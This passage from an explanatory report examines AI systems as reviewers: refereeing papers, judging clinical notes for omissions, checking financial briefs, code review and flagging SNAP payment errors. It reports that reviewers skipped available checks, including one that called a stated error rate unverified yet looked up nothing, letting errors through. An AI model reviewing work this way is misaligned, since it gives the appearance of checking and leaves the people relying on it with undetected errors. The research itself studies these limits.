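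|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported citations | 18% | 27% | 47% |
| Wrong numbers | 80% | 91% | 80% |
| Mathematics | 76% | 71% | 74% |
| General, such as contradictions | 73% | 56% | 82% |
| All | 61% | 61% | 71% |

Claude Code did best at checking numbers because it could write and run short programs to recalculate them. It could also have downloaded the cited papers, but it never did. Skepthical did best at checking citations because its design requires it to retrieve and read the cited papers. This advantage disappeared in the machine-learning papers, probably because the models had already been trained on more of that literature.

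When the researchers asked Claude Code for a referee report in a single sentence, it ran no programs and found 29% of the errors. With detailed instructions, it found 61%. An organisation that relies on an AI reviewer therefore has to make sure that the necessary checks happen, because the reviewer may not use the tools it has.

For most systems, fewer than 10% of the problems they raised in unaltered papers were clearly false. Mathematical objections were much less reliable. Across the leading systems, 30% of these objections were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Language models made many of these judgments, and the researchers compared the scoring of planted errors with a person's scoring on only one paper.

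Skepthical raised 106 problems in the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, about seven per paper. Only about three of the 106 were clearly false, but an author or editor would still have to consider all of them. Zubeldia and colleagues also excluded the questions of whether a paper's experiments were adequate or its findings important, so the scores don't measure how well AI could replace a referee's broader judgment.

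### Why omissions are hard for AI judges

Clinics now use AI to write notes from recorded consultations, and some developers use a second model, called a judge, to compare each note with the transcript. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether such judges detect missing facts. They made 500 pairs of notes, with a single error in one note of each pair. In 298 pairs the flawed note left out a fact, and in the rest it added or altered one.

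Eight designs of judge scored the notes. They gave the flawed note the worse score in 79% to 94% of pairs with added or altered facts, but in only 50% to 63% of pairs with omissions, where guessing would achieve 50%. A clinic would not have a perfect note for comparison, so the researchers also measured how often judges flagged notes one at a time:

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
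|---|---|---|
| Ask once whether the note is accurate | 10% | 9% |
| Ask once whether it is accurate and complete | 40% | 32% |
| Score accuracy and completeness eight times | 8% | 7% |
| List the facts, then check each one separately | 25% | 3% |
| List and check the facts in a single prompt | 37% | 6% |

Asking about completeness made the judge more likely to fault any note, but hardly better at identifying the incomplete ones. Fox and colleagues explain that the judge can compare an added fact with the transcript, but a missing fact leaves no text in the note to check. If the judge first lists the facts in the transcript, it can search the note for each one.

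This helped, but not enough to replace a human reader. If 100 of 1,000 notes lacked a fact they should contain, the single-prompt method would catch 37 of them, miss 63, and wrongly flag 56 other notes. Both methods also did badly when the missing fact still appeared elsewhere in the note.

The judges in the first three rows had to answer without reasoning first, and all came from one family of models. One design did better with a second family, flagging about 20% of the notes with omissions and at most 4% of the complete ones, but the gap between omissions and other errors remained.

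People may not share this weakness. In the earlier study of drafted patient messages, physicians missed omissions about as often as other errors, though they missed most of both. That was a different task, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Listing facts also works only for facts on record. At the agency, it could catch a report that ignored a request in the client's file, but not one that ignored the phone call about wholesale orders, because nobody wrote the call down.

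### An AI reviewer with the wrong error rate

An AI reviewer can also fail by checking too little. Lijo tested this with short briefs, each giving nine financial figures for three companies. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one figure at a time in the companies' official filings. Under its instructions, each lookup took three minutes and each escaped error lost ten hours. A full check therefore took 27 minutes, which was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

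In the main test, 12 of the 40 draft briefs (30%) had a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked every figure and no errors got through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it checked about two of the nine figures in each brief, and nine briefs (22.5%) went out with an error.

The reviewer corrected every wrong figure that its lookups exposed, but in most reviews it looked up nothing because the stated rate made checking seem not worthwhile. Lijo's model predicts the same loss from misplaced trust in people, although this experiment used only one AI model, which was following costs written into its instructions.

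When Lijo added an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, errors still escaped in 17.5% of briefs. In 26 of the 40 reviews, the AI wrote that the 3% figure was unverified but then checked nothing.

A better remedy is to take the decision away from the reviewer. A company could require all nine lookups every time. The three-minute figure did not reflect human time, since the machine did the lookups, and Lijo's experiment of more than 540 sessions would have cost $9.27 at list prices, or less than two cents per session. If the drafts were almost always right, requiring every lookup would waste computing time, but not human attention.

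### Automatic code review in use

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 GitHub projects, from the years before and after AI reviewers arrived. In projects that adopted AI agents as reviewers, decisions tended to be faster when an agent started the review or several agents took part, but the paper found no matching improvement in review quality.

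The study can't show that the agents caused the faster decisions, because projects may have used agents more on simple changes. Still, the result fits the records of the company He and colleagues studied, where automated reviews spread while the share of changes with a human comment fell. In both cases AI helped move work through the queue, with little sign that it improved the checking.

AI reviewers also don't free people from directing agents. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* sorted people's comments on coding agents' pull requests in popular projects. About 65% of the comments evaluated the change or dealt with the review process, and 28% gave instructions to an agent. The counts don't measure how long either kind of comment took.

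Some developers now use one copy of a model to read what another copy writes. Bodkin and colleagues quote a researcher at OpenAI who says there is "really no choice but to ask another astra" to read what the company's Astra model produces. A fresh copy may catch slips, but it is likely to share the first copy's misunderstandings.

### Flags, corrections and ordinary review

An organisation can use a fallible machine checker safely if people still look for the errors it can't detect. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated this arrangement for SNAP, the main food assistance programme in the United States. From October 2027, states will have to pay part of the cost of benefits if their overpayments and underpayments add up to 6% or more of spending. Experienced staff can check cases before payment, but states don't have enough of these staff to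 check every case.

The simulation compared three ways to use their time:

- **Risk scores:** a statistical model ranks cases by how likely they are to contain an error, and staff search the riskiest ones.
- **AI flags:** a language model compares the documents with what the caseworker entered and flags specific discrepancies, such as wages that don't match a payslip. Staff confirm and correct them.
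- **Both:** staff deal with the AI's flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, then search cases that have no flags.

Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, AI flags alone brought 19 below that level, risk scores alone brought 25, and the two combined brought 26. Where risk scores alone and the combination could both reach the target, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much staff time.

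AI flags alone fell short because some errors leave no trace in the file. In Massachusetts, staff ran out of flags to check before the state reached the target. If an applicant never mentions a second job, the AI has no document to compare. Ordinary review can find some of these errors because an experienced person may ask about missing information.

The simulation used real records of payment errors, but no AI system read any case files. Chohlas-Wood assumed that AI would flag 80% of the visible errors, that 80% of its flags would be right, and that staff would correct 80% of the real errors they checked. At five minutes per flag, each correction takes 5 / (0.8 × 0.8), or about 8 minutes. An ordinary check of one part of a case takes 10 minutes and succeeds half the time, so each correction takes 20 minutes even if every part checked contains an error. Much of the time saved therefore follows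 from the assumptions.

Chohlas-Wood varied these assumptions, and the combination stayed cheaper than risk scores alone in most jurisdictions. The result for AI alone was much less stable, with between 14 and 27 jurisdictions brought below the threshold depending on which kinds of error the AI could detect. A state that doesn't yet know which errors its AI misses has good reason to keep the ordinary review.

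The design also has a gap because once the AI flags something in a case, staff check only the flag. They could catch a wrong wage entry but miss an undisclosed job in the same household. This gap is one reason the District of Columbia missed the target. By contrast, in the Swedish mammography trial, a radiologist read every image regardless of the software's score. A state could narrow the gap by fully checking a random sample of flagged and unflagged cases, which would also show how much the AI misses.

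### The work that remains for people

These methods differ in how much human work they take away:

| Machine check | Work it removes | Work it leaves | Work it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Reading the proof for errors | Confirming the statement and understanding the result | Maintaining and comparing checkers |
| AI review of papers or code | Part of the search for errors | Noticing omissions and judging what matters | Sorting the comments |
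| Checking a list of facts | Part of the comparison with the source | Supplying facts that nobody recorded | Deciding whether a missing fact matters |
| AI flags with ordinary review | Searching for the errors it flags | Correcting errors and searching unflagged cases | Dismissing false flags |

Only formal proof removes a whole task, because people can trust the result without looking for errors themselves. The other methods save time only if dealing with the machine's comments is faster than the search it replaces. An AI reviewer that produces 50 comments per paper may improve the paper but take up more of the editor's time. That could be worthwhile, but the editor's attention would still be the limit.

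Work can pass even a perfect check without anyone understanding it. This is less urgent for a theorem, which stays true while mathematicians work out why. But software has to change, so somebody needs to understand it however many automated checks it has passed. The audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose would test for that understanding.
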